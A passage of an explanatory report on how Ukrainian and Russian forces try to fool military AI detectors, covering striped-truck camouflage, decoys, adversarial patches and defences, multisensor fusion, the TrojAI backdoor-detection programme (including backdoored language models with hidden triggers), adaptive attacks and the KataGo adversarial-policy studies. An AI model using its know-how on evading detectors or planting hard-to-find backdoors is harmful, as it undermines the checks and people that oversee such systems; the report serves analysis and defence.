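A person who sees a striped truck will recognise it as a truck. Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation of an Economist article, reported in July that people still flew most combat drones remotely. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express expected the striped paint to have only a slight psychological effect on an operator, according to Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026).

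Defense Express added that an operator with a thermal camera might not notice the stripes at all. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, made a similar point in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana. She said paint offers very little protection if a drone finds trucks mainly by the heat of their engines. Ukrainian drones reportedly use both thermal and visible-light cameras. Nick Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, said the stripes' effect would depend on how the software combined the two images and on whether the paint also changed the truck's heat signature.

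The stripes also make a truck more conspicuous. Newdick points out that they help only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera. Engineers could also train a drone to detect the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. Marijan warned that a model trained too heavily on stripes might raise false alarms over a logo on a civilian vehicle or printing on a building.

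One of the Russian bloggers who publicised the trucks doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms, and wrote that it could only be tested in combat. But paint is cheap and quick to apply, so even a small reduction in losses would justify the effort, provided that the stripes did not attract more attacks than they prevented.

### What happened next

Neither side has published a result. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was also adapting, but he refused to discuss details. The Azov officer said in June that no Russian measure was yet protecting the supply routes effectively. He mentioned nets and men with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads. He also mentioned Ukrainian answers to the measures he expected next, but did not specify them. He was speaking about the whole Russian effort, and he had an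 obvious interest in describing it as a failure.

By July some Russian drones also had dazzle paint, presumably to confuse Ukrainian interceptor drones. Infobae quotes Brave1 as saying that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia, again without figures. The spread of the paint shows that some Russian units thought it worth trying, but not that it worked.

Analysts identified 130 medium-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. This is the best available count, but it does little to show whether painted stripes protect trucks, because it does not separate striped trucks from plain ones. The first pictures of stripes appeared only at the end of that month, so nearly all the strikes probably hit plain trucks. A similar count for June or July could rise because Ukraine had more drones, or fall because Russia sent fewer trucks,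 regardless of whether the paint worked.

### Decoys and their prices

A decoy can be useful even if the enemy later recognises it, because the enemy may already have fired a missile at it. Since 2024 Russia has launched unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones, made of foam and wood, alongside armed Shahed and Geran drones. Each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, a ball-shaped reflector that sends radar waves back towards their source and makes a small drone look larger on radar. A defender who suspects that a drone is a decoy may still have to shoot it down, because if the guess is wrong, the drone could destroy a power station.

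The most detailed figures come from an October 2026 War on the Rocks article on deception by Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in Russian attacks. The prices below are from the same article.

| Decoy | Price of decoy | Weapon used against it | Price of weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerbera or Parodiya drone | under $10,000 | Western surface-to-air missile | several hundred thousand to several million dollars |
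| Gerbera or Parodiya drone | under $10,000 | Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 |
| High-quality inflatable vehicle | $10,000–100,000 | Javelin anti-tank missile | about $217,000 in 2021 |
| High-quality inflatable vehicle | $10,000–100,000 | Small attack drone | $400, without special sensor or explosives |

When a Russian decoy drone draws a $500,000 missile, the defender spends at least 50 times what Russia spent on the decoy. If the defender uses a Sting interceptor drone instead, Russia may lose more money than the defender. On the ground, a $10,000 inflatable vehicle would have to absorb 25 attack drones at $400 each to match its own cost, although it may be worth far more if it keeps one drone away from a real air-defence system.

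These figures need some caution because Maurin has a commercial interest in the subject as the founder of Fog Defence, which makes electronic decoys. The article does acknowledge that no documents show anyone using electronic decoys cheap enough to match small attack drones. It also presents the idea that decoys overload automated classifiers as a hypothesis, because outsiders cannot observe the classifiers' outputs.

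### A false call for help

Maurin's own account is one of the few field reports that describe both a deception and the reaction to it. On the night of 5 January 2025, the command post near Pokrovsk did not know whether Ukrainian or Russian soldiers held a trench that its men were due to occupy at Kotlyne the next day. The staff knew that Russian forces were listening to their radio, so Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called the command centre for help.

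Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone with a thermal camera recorded two figures coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner. They began to search the trench. Maurin concluded that the Russians had intercepted the call, which had revealed who held the position, and had sent the soldiers to check.

The short delay and the search make this interpretation convincing, though it rests on one person's account of one night. The account is evidence about people who acted on a voice they heard on the radio, and no automated classifier appears in it. Maurin proposes that armies could use false signals to deceive the enemy's software in a similar way, but calls this "my proposal, not an observed result".

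Ukrainian troops have also used sound to deceive Russian soldiers. Before an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play Ukrainian voices, according to *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025). Ground robots and drones then attacked elsewhere and took a section of trench.

In September 2026 Ukraine's Third Army Corps used false signals on a larger scale in Operation Vivaldi, when it retook the settlement of Nove and the heights around it. Its commander called deception a key factor in the success. But the corps had also struck Russian jamming equipment and drone crews, kept its plans strictly secret and, by its own account, disrupted about 20,000 Russian drones. The false signals may have mattered a great deal, but the result alone does not show how much they contributed.

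### American plans to deceive with drones

The US Army is considering similar methods. Colonel Timothy Price, who commands the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany, described two of them at a conference in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army 2nd Cavalry plans drone decoys to fool enemy sensors*. Cheap drones would fly into the enemy's area to make the enemy switch on radars and jammers, which American forces could locate. Ground robots with radio transmitters would imitate preparations to cross a minefield in one place while the real crossing happened elsewhere.

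These were concepts, and Price announced no programme and named no product. They came from Project Flytrap, a series of Army experiments in Europe on defence against drones. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) describes deception as an emerging primary task for the Army's uncrewed vehicles.

Soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division already have a transmitter that makes them appear to be somewhere else, according to AFCEA's *Army Authorities Expect New Tools To Help Advance TiC 2.0*. In an exercise described in The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery*, troops combined inflatable decoys with false radio signals. The signals matter because an inflatable without them may fool a camera but not a system that also detects radio signals. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024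 that advanced algorithms would quickly discount a simple inflatable F-35, and that a decoy also had to imitate the activity around a real aircraft.

### Was it the AI, the operator or neither?

Suppose a striped truck drives 100 kilometres to the front and arrives safely. The detector may have missed it, or the operator may have ignored the detector's report. Jamming or a net may have stopped the drone, the operator may have preferred a fuel tanker, or there may have been no drone. The driver cannot tell which of these happened and may conclude that the paint worked.

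If few trucks had stripes, the survival of every striped truck would be only weak evidence that the stripes worked. Suppose drones hit 4% of all trucks on a road and paint makes no difference. The chance that 20 striped trucks all get through is then 0.96²⁰, or about 44%.

Published videos have the opposite bias, because a unit that destroys a striped truck has dramatic footage to release, while a unit whose software missed one has no such footage and may not know that it missed anything. If Ukraine discovered that stripes fooled the Hornet, it would have good reason to keep quiet while its engineers retrained the model. Russia would also have reason to hide the success, so that Ukraine didn't learn of it and fix the model.

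Military habits add to the difficulty. According to Ryan and Singer, American doctrine treats the enemy's sensors mainly as a way to get false information to the enemy commander. Planners therefore judge a deception by what the commander does, and a commander may make the same mistake whether software or an analyst misread the picture. Ryan and Singer also found that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on lessons from Ukraine had examined deception. Referees in the Zhurihe exercise could tell both sides what had happened, but in a war each army usually knows only its own side of events.

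To find out what effect the paint had, an investigator would need the drone's original video, the model version, its detection threshold and its score for the truck in each frame. They would also need a log of what the operator saw and chose, and independent proof that the truck was there. The following table shows how these records could help distinguish between the possible reasons a real truck escaped.

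| Detector | Operator | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Did not report the truck | Recognised it in the video but could not attack in time | The AI was fooled |
| Reported the truck | Dismissed it as harmless or false | The operator was fooled |
| Did not report the truck | Did not recognise it in the video | Both were fooled |
| Reported the truck | Chose to attack, but the drone failed to hit | Neither was fooled |

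Even then, the stripes might not have caused the miss, since detectors also miss plain trucks. The investigator would have to compare many striped and plain trucks on the same roads, seen from similar heights and in similar light. If crews had painted only the trucks on the most dangerous routes, striped trucks could have suffered higher losses than plain ones even if the paint helped.

Testing only the AI would be much easier for Ukraine. Its engineers could paint a captured KamAZ, fly a Hornet over it by day and night, and compare the detector's scores with those for an unpainted truck. This would take a few days. It would show whether Humphreys and De Cubber were right about this model, but not how many trucks the paint saved, because that also depends on how closely tired operators watch the video when the software has detected nothing.

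## Can defenders keep up?

Defenders can usually recover from a countermeasure once they have examples of it, but most published defences weaken when an attacker studies them and changes method. Keeping up therefore depends on speed and cost as well as on how good any one defence is.

### Training on attacked images

The most direct defence is to train the system on examples of the countermeasure, as Ukraine could do with pictures of striped trucks. This worked against radar reflectors in the RAND simulation described earlier.

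Adversarial training extends the idea to attacks that no opponent has used yet. At each step of training, a program calculates which changes to the pictures would most mislead the current model, and the model then learns the correct labels for the changed pictures.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues tested adversarial training in 2017 on small pictures of everyday things in ten categories, using an attack that could change every pixel slightly. The attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to about 4%. A network with adversarial training was 87% accurate on unaltered pictures and 46% accurate under attack. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had raised accuracy under attack to about 74% by using artificially generated training pictures and far more computing power. They estimated that further increases in scale would raise it to about 90% at most.

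Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and often makes the model less accurate on unaltered pictures. It also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, so a model trained to resist faint changes across a whole picture may still fail when a bright patch is added.

### Finding the patch itself

Most calculated patches look unlike anything else in an aerial picture, so a defender can train a second detector to find them. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, pasted ten older patches onto satellite images, including the aircraft patches that Adhikari and colleagues designed. The second detector found them with an F1 score of 0.999 out of 1, where both misses and false alarms lower the score.

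Van Etten then designed 24 new patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses from a drone, and made many of them partly transparent so they would be harder to notice. The patch finder was trained on ten of the new patches and searched for all 24.

| Patches (Van Etten, digital tests) | F1 for finding the vehicles | F1 for finding the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | not applicable |
| Average of 24 new patches | 0.38 | 0.68 |
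| First black-and-white patch | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Second black-and-white patch | 0.38 | 0.12 |

On average, the patches were easier to find than the vehicles had been without them. Large, opaque patches hid vehicles best but were also the easiest to find. The two black-and-white patches avoided this trade-off, hiding vehicles without being easy to find. Van Etten suspects this is because they differed too much from the ten patches used in training, which would be another case of distribution shift.

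A patch finder needs extra computing for every picture, and these tests do not show how many false alarms it would raise over a large area without patches. An opponent could also lay cheap printed sheets on empty ground to waste the reviewers' time.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the 2025 study with the phone test described earlier, compared 11 defences against 13 kinds of patch attack. Training defences on more varied patches improved average precision by about 15 points, but attacks designed against a particular defence still got past many defences.

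### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A few defences come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) protects a classifier against one patch of limited size anywhere in a picture. It covers part of the picture with a blank square, records the classifier's label, and repeats this with the square in other positions. The positions overlap so that at least one hides the whole patch.

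If all the labels agree, the program accepts that label. If they disagree, it takes each picture that produced a minority label and adds a second square, trying every position in turn. It accepts the minority label only if that label never changes, and otherwise keeps the majority label.

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of squares. If it does, an attacker's patch cannot keep a wrong label the same throughout the second round, because one of the second squares will cover the patch and restore the right label. When the first square already covers the patch, the label stays right wherever the second square goes. The final label is therefore correct whatever the patch looks like, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

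The protected classifier was 84% accurate on photographs in 1,000 categories when there was no attack. The guarantee held for 62% of the pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the image. But the classifier has to run dozens of times on each picture, and the guarantee covers only a single small patch, so it offers no protection against a painted vehicle, a net or a new shape. Xiang and colleagues adapted the approach to detectors in 2023, but the limit on patch size remained.

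### Combining different sensors

Camouflage that matches the colour of a field may not match its temperature or the way it reflects light. In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) put three cameras on a drone to exploit these differences. The first records 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, which can distinguish paint or netting from living plants. The second measures the direction in which light waves vibrate (their polarisation), which depends on the material and roughness of the surface reflecting them. The third records heat.

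Each camera has its own detector. The system reports a vehicle if at least two detectors find the same type of vehicle in the same place, or if one finds it with a confidence above 0.75.

| Method (Wang and colleagues) | Average precision | Share of reports that were correct | Share of vehicles found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation camera, the best single one | 77.2% | 91.7% | 61.6% |
| One detector using all three images | 78.3% | 92.1% | 63.6% |
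| Three detectors that vote | 82.7% | 89.9% | 70.4% |

The vote found more vehicles but produced slightly more false alarms, and took only 16 milliseconds on a computer aboard the drone. In one example, the heat camera missed a metal tank because bare metal gives off little infrared radiation. The detectors also learned to classify metal and plastic tanks as separate types, which could help an analyst recognise a plastic decoy.

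The voting system depends heavily on matching positions between cameras. The vehicles filled less than 0.04% of each picture, so a small alignment error could stop two boxes around the same vehicle from overlapping. Wang and colleagues therefore enlarge small boxes before comparing them. Without this step, average precision fell from 82.7% to 26.0%. Zhu and colleagues attacked a different kind of combined detector by shifting the vehicle in one of its images, so alignment is an obvious weak point for an opponent to test.

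The test vehicles were scale models, and nobody adapted their camouflage to defeat the system. An opponent could usually avoid detection by hiding from two of the three cameras. The defender could instead report everything that any one camera finds, but would then get more false alarms.

### False radar echoes

A radar calculates the distance to an object from the time an echo takes to return:

*R* = *c* · *t* / 2

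Here *R* is the distance, *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time. A deception jammer records the radar's pulse and sends back a copy. If it delays the copy by one millionth of a second, the false echo appears 150 metres farther away than the jammer. In a common trick, the jammer first returns a strong copy with almost no delay, so the radar tracks it instead of the aircraft's own echo. It then gradually increases the delay, which draws the radar's tracking away from the aircraft.

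*Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) divides the defences into prevention, detection and mitigation. To prevent deception, a radar can change its pulse each time, so that a copy of an old pulse no longer matches. To detect it, the defender can use several receivers in different places and check whether their measurements fit a single real object. Digital jammers can also leave small errors in the copied signal that software may recognise. To mitigate the effect, the radar can combine signals from several antennas to suppress those coming from the direction or distance of the false echoes.

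These methods require more complex signals, more computing or more receivers. Calatrava and colleagues find the studies hard to compare systematically because their assumptions differ so much. They also describe jamming and its countermeasures as developing together. For example, digital equipment introduced in the 1990s let jammers copy pulses almost perfectly and defeat radars that had resisted earlier jammers. Changing the pulse doesn't help against a metal corner reflector, which reflects the new pulse just as a real vehicle would.

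### Looking for backdoors

A buyer of a finished model often cannot inspect its training data. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, therefore looked for backdoors in the models themselves. It began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods for detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights. It is fast, but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably produces one suspicious output. In the earlier example of launchers mislabelled as tankers, it might recover something resembling the orange tarpaulin. This method was generally more successful but needs much more computing power.

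The agency tested the methods on collections of clean and poisoned models that the researchers had not seen. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a method gives a random poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On object detectors, the best reported AUCs for trigger inversion were 0.96 in one round and 0.93 in another. On language models, two teams achieved a perfect 1.00.

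That perfect score depended on favourable conditions. The language models had about seven billion parameters, and each trigger was a fixed phrase that worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers used 12 poisoned models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely across four methods that had previously scored perfectly, and the worst did little better than chance. Reese and colleagues call today's large language models an unsolved security problem, because a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase.

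Even a detection method that scores well can raise many false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models contain a backdoor, and a method catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones. It will flag 9 poisoned models and 99 clean ones. Some clean models also have what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are false shortcuts they learned on their own, such as associating cows with grass. An opponent might be able to exploit those too.

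The programme's methods could weaken a backdoor, but they could not guarantee to remove it completely without harming the model's normal performance. A defender who suspects a backdoor may do better to replace the model, if a cleaner one is available.

### Tracing data to its source

Data provenance is a record of where data came from and who has changed it. A developer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each training file and calculate it again before use. If someone has replaced the picture at an old web address, the codes will not match. A camera can also sign each image with a secret key, which lets an analyst confirm that the image came from that camera and has not changed since.

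A hash detects any change to a file, so it also rejects a picture that a website has only resized. A digital signature on a photograph does not show whether the launcher in it is real or inflatable. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to check all the outside data and models it uses, and recommend combining provenance records with filters and continuous monitoring.

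### Why the attacker must know the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. The study examined nine defences recently accepted at a leading conference. Seven relied on making it hard to calculate which changes to an input would fool the model. New attacks defeated six completely and the seventh partly.

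A patch finder illustrates the problem. The patches in Van Etten's tests were designed to fool only the vehicle detector. An attacker who knew about the patch finder could add its score to the objective:

*L*(*P*) = *S*(vehicle) + *λ* · *S*(patch)

The program would then look for a patch *P* that keeps both scores low, with *λ* setting the weight of the second. That patch might hide the vehicle less well, but a test on older patches could not show how much less.

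*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says that testing a defence against an attacker who ignores it is useful only as a basic check. The paper describes attacks that defeated 13 published defences. The designers had tried to test these defences against adaptive attacks, but in most cases the attacks they used were too weak. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns Google's language models, likewise warns that testing with fixed attacks can make a defence look more protective than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues conclude that developers should test language-model defences against strong attackers who adapt to them.

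A defence that an informed attacker can beat may still be useful against a Russian truck crew that has no copy of the detector and so cannot run the calculations above. But the test gives the defender a figure to plan for if the model leaks.

### What GARD and SABER have published

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems for the Pentagon. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), set out to develop defences against broad categories of attack, because existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks. DARPA's *GARD* page lists a platform for repeatable tests, a toolbox of attacks and defences, training material, and a collection of photographs of printed patches in real places. These are mostly research aids rather than a finished defence for a military detector. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon planned to end the project in fiscal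 2024 and that its AI office had received some of the tools.

The second programme, SABER, is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most earlier attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's *SABER* page says the security risks of AI on the battlefield therefore "remain largely unknown".

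DARPA's SABER programme is due to last 24 months. After four months of planning, the red team attacks uncrewed ground vehicles for nine months and then repeats the exercise with drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and a laser scanner, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider effects on more than one sensor and will receive different amounts of inside information, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

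Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that the defence company BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract. DARPA has not published results from the exercises. Any results will concern vehicles that drive or fly themselves, so they may be of little use in judging systems that search satellite pictures or summarise reports.

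Commercial language models are a separate problem because armed forces use them but do not control their development. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US government pay red teams to try to plant backdoors at leading AI companies. Experts in hacking networks and experts in attacking models would work in separate exercises, because few people have both skills.

Red teams are expensive, and a failed attack shows only that one team could not find a weakness in the time it had. But *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) points out that testing a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence about how it will behave against an active opponent.

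### Go programs that lost again after retraining

The board game Go provides the best evidence of what happens when attackers and defenders keep adapting. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacking program played poorly by normal standards, but it led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured it. It won 97% of games against one strong version of KataGo, and human players learned to copy the trick.

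KataGo's developer then added positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training against the new version, the attacker won 92% of games. This training took only 8% of the computing used for the defence, and the attacker still won by a slight variation of the same trick.

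The team next had an attacker and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the attackers from previous rounds. A new attacker that had not taken part then won 81% of its games against that defender, using less than 5% as much computing. Replacing KataGo's neural network with one of a different design did not remove the weakness either.

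The defences still had some effect. The new attacker won less often when KataGo had more time to search for moves, and in the 2022 study, beating a retrained version took more computing power. Yet Go should be an easy case for a defender, since the rules are fixed and an attacker can make only legal moves. The program learned to resist particular versions of a trick that a person can quickly learn to avoid.

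The comparison with war is limited in an important way, because the researchers could play against KataGo as often as they wanted and query its neural network about any position. An army rarely has that kind of access to an enemy's detector.

### How fast must a defender retrain?

The retraining cycle is the time a defender needs to notice a new countermeasure, gather examples, retrain the model and deploy it. Suppose an opponent changes its camouflage pattern every 30 days. Each change lowers the detection rate from 90% to 40% until the defender deploys a retrained model, which restores it to 90%.

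With a 20-day cycle, the defender has 20 days at 40% and 10 days at 90%. The average is

(20 × 40 + 10 × 90) / 30 ≈ 57%

With a 5-day cycle, it is

(5 × 40 + 25 × 90) / 30 ≈ 82%

| Retraining cycle | Average if the pattern changes every 30 days | Average if it changes every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 82% | 65% |
| 10 days | 73% | 40% |
| 20 days | 57% | 40% |

The result depends on how quickly the opponent changes the pattern compared with how quickly the defender gets a new model. If the opponent always changes the pattern before the new model arrives, detection never recovers. The 2014 study *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* reached a similar conclusion about computer networks whose defenders keep switching between different systems. It found that variety among the systems protects best in short encounters, and that what matters most is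 how long the encounter lasts compared with the time an attacker needs to prepare a new method.

Training may be the shortest part of the cycle, because the defender first has to discover that the model is missing something. If that took a week, a 5-day cycle would become 12 days, more than doubling the time at 40%.

The opponent also needs time to adapt. If it has 1,000 trucks and can repaint 50 a day, a new pattern takes 20 days to reach all of them. The defender can photograph the first trucks and start retraining its model before the last ones are repainted. Once the new model is ready, the defender can send it to a whole fleet of connected drones within hours.

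An attacker whose backdoor has several triggers could avoid repainting. *NNoculation* (2020) describes an attacker who uses two triggers first, waits for the defender to retrain, and then switches to a third. The defence removed the first two in one round of retraining and the third in the next, but each trigger worked until the defender had seen it. The Go experiments suggest keeping old examples in the training data, since defenders that did so could still beat earlier attackers.

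The average is also a poor guide to detection on the days that matter most. An opponent planning one large movement could keep its best pattern unused until then. Detection would fall to 40% on that day, whether the defender normally retrained in 5 days or 20. This would be risky for the opponent, however, because the pattern would be untested.

### When the defender keeps the pictures

If an observer stores images, a disguise has to keep working long after it is used. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) make this argument about face recognition in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. They studied tools that slightly alter photographs before people post them online. The alterations are meant to stop a company that trains its model on these photographs from recognising the same person in an ordinary picture.

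The user has to choose the alteration before posting the photograph and cannot change it once the company has a copy, which the company can keep until it has a better model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that newer models overcame older alterations, and that a company with access to one of the alteration tools could train a model to resist it. They conclude that there is no real arms race, because the user cannot respond once the company adapts.

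The same reasoning applies to a launcher that was successfully disguised when a satellite photographed it. If the defender retrains its detector 20 days later and runs it on the stored pictures, it may find where the launcher was. That is too late to strike it there, but it could reveal a base, a favourite hiding place or the true number of launchers. In the 30-day example, the defender could eventually recover many of the detections it missed at 40%.

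Stored images help only if they contain enough information. No future model can find a launcher inside a barn from a photograph of the roof, or recover a pattern that the camera blurred into a single pixel. Russian decoys and false radio signals may also have served their purpose long before anyone re-examines the recordings.

### Unpredictable collection and secrecy

Security games are mathematical models in which a defender divides limited resources among several targets and an opponent responds. Since 2007, Los Angeles airport has used a program based on such a model to vary its vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The same method can help decide where to send a drone.

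Suppose a missile crew can use either of two roads, and the defender has one drone. A successful trip is worth 2 points to the crew, discovery costs it 4, and staying hidden is worth 0. If the drone watches the same road every day, the crew takes the other and gains 2. If the defender tosses a coin each morning, the chance of discovery on either road is 50%. The crew's expected result is

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1

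The crew does better to stay hidden, although the defender has no more drones than before. Now suppose that a disguise reduces the chance that the drone recognises the launcher from 100% to 60%. The chance of discovery on either road falls to 30%, and the expected result becomes

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.2

The crew will now go, so camouflage that works less than half the time can still change an opponent's decision. A modest improvement in the detector could change it back. The drawback of random collection is that the defender will sometimes watch the less useful road.

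The coin toss deters the crew only if it knows that a drone may be there. If the drone were secret, the crew would drive out and the defender would discover half the trips. A defender therefore does better to disclose the drone if it mainly wants to keep launchers off the roads, and to keep it secret if it wants to find them. Secrecy is also more useful when the crew can easily avoid the drone, for example through a tunnel, because a crew that knew about the drone would then change its route instead of staying put. Brazil's forest alerts probably both deterred landowners and led them to evade detection.

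*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) shows that whether a defender does better by hiding resources or announcing a strategy depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. A defender can also combine the two, for example by announcing that drones patrol a region but not where they fly or what their detectors miss.

MeriTalk reported that GARD's manager compared research on AI defences with cryptography, where openness has improved the technology because outsiders can try to break it. An armed force can use a published defence without disclosing its own model's weights or detection threshold. Keeping these secret should slow an opponent down, although secrecy did little to protect the network in the RAND test.

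### Which conditions favour each side?

The defender generally gains an advantage over time when the opponent's objects are numerous and have to keep appearing. With a fleet of supply trucks, the defender can collect new pictures every day and retrain one model for use on every drone, while the owner has to pay for each change of paint. Using different kinds of sensor adds to the opponent's costs, since a pattern that deceives a colour camera may not work against thermal sensors or radar. Fixed sites are also at a disadvantage, because the defender can examine them again with a better model.

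The opponent has the advantage when it needs to succeed only once or for a short time. A launcher that has to stay hidden for ten minutes can benefit from a disguise that will be useless next month. The defender also has few examples of rare objects to train the model on, and when the model misses one, the defender gets no sign that it needs retraining. The opponent gains a further advantage if it has captured a copy of the model, because it can then test new camouflage patterns privately instead of risking vehicles.

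A disguise may therefore get a missile crew safely to its firing point, but the defender can still use the stored pictures later to help count the launchers and find their base.

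## How far can an analyst trust an AI assessment of a deceptive opponent?

An analyst can trust a detector's reports, or the absence of a report, only as far as the detector's tested error rates still hold against an opponent who is trying to change them. Simple arithmetic shows how much a countermeasure should alter an assessment, but it is harder to judge how likely the opponent is to be using it.

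### What a silent detector is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a missile launcher is in an area. A drone searches the area, and its detector reports no launcher. In tests, the detector found 90% of launchers and raised a false alarm in 5% of the areas without one.

Imagine 1,000 such areas. About 300 contain a launcher, and the detector misses 10% of those, or 30. The other 700 are empty, and the detector is silent in 95% of those, or 665. The share of silent areas that contain a launcher is

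30 / (30 + 665) ≈ 4%

Silence has lowered the probability from 30% to 4%, and a commander might reasonably send the drone elsewhere.

Now suppose that every crew has camouflage that cuts detection from 90% to 40%. The detector misses 60% of the 300 launchers, or 180, and the calculation becomes

180 / (180 + 665) ≈ 21%

The analyst sees the same empty map, but a launcher is about five times as likely to be there.

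In practice the analyst seldom knows whether a crew has the camouflage. If it is as likely as not, the detector finds 90% of half the launchers and 40% of the other half, an average of 65%. It misses 105, which gives

105 / (105 + 665) ≈ 14%

Of the 105 launchers the AI missed, 90 are camouflaged. When the AI reports no launcher, one is less likely to be there, but any that is there is probably camouflaged.

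Decoys increase the false alarm rate. Suppose the opponent uses the camouflage and also puts out so many decoys that the detector raises a false alarm in 40% of the areas without a launcher. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. It is now 0.40 / 0.40 = 1 for a report of a launcher and 0.60 / 0.60 = 1 for silence. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability of a launcher unchanged, so it stays at 30% whether or not the detector reports one. The flight has provided no information about the launcher, but the map looks the same as it would after a useful flight.

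| Conditions | Launchers found | False alarms | Probability after silence | Probability after a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 90% | 5% | 4% | 89% |
| Camouflage as likely as not | 65% | 5% | 14% | 85% |
| Camouflage certain | 40% | 5% | 21% | 77% |
| Decoys only | 90% | 40% | 7% | 49% |
| Camouflage and decoys | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Camouflage mostly causes an AI system to miss real targets, so a lack of detections becomes weaker evidence that nothing is there. Decoys mostly cause false detections. An analyst who expects camouflage nets but no decoys can therefore still put a good deal of trust in a detection.

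Searching again helps less than it seems to, because a net that hid the launcher on the first pass is still there on the second. If the error rates from the tests held and each pass were independent, a second pass that found nothing would lower the probability that the launcher is there to about 0.5%. But if the launcher is as likely as not to be camouflaged, the probability after two such passes is about 8%, some 17 times higher.

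### When two sensors agree

Agreement between sensors has the same weakness. If a camera and a radar each miss 10% of launchers, and their misses are independent, both will miss a given launcher only 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10).

If 40% of launchers carry a countermeasure that defeats both sensors, such as a net that blocks the view and scatters radar waves, the two together miss all of those and 1% of the rest:

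0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.406

If two sensors each miss 10% of launchers independently, and the opponent then uses a net that hides 40% of launchers from both, together they miss about 41%. Either sensor alone would miss 46%, so the second adds very little. A third sensor that the net also defeats would leave the figure at about 40%. If the net did not affect the third sensor, and it too missed 10% of launchers independently, the figure would fall to about 4%. An extra sensor therefore helps much more if the opponent would need a different trick to defeat it.

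Sensors can also agree on something false, such as an inflatable decoy that sends out radio signals.

AI can create this problem among analysts too. According to an essay summarised in Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, American agencies will probably come to rely on the same underlying models and overlapping data. A single error could then mislead several agencies, and their matching conclusions would look like independent confirmation. The essay gives no example, but the arithmetic for the camera and the radar would apply to the agencies too.

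### Why past accuracy is a poor guide

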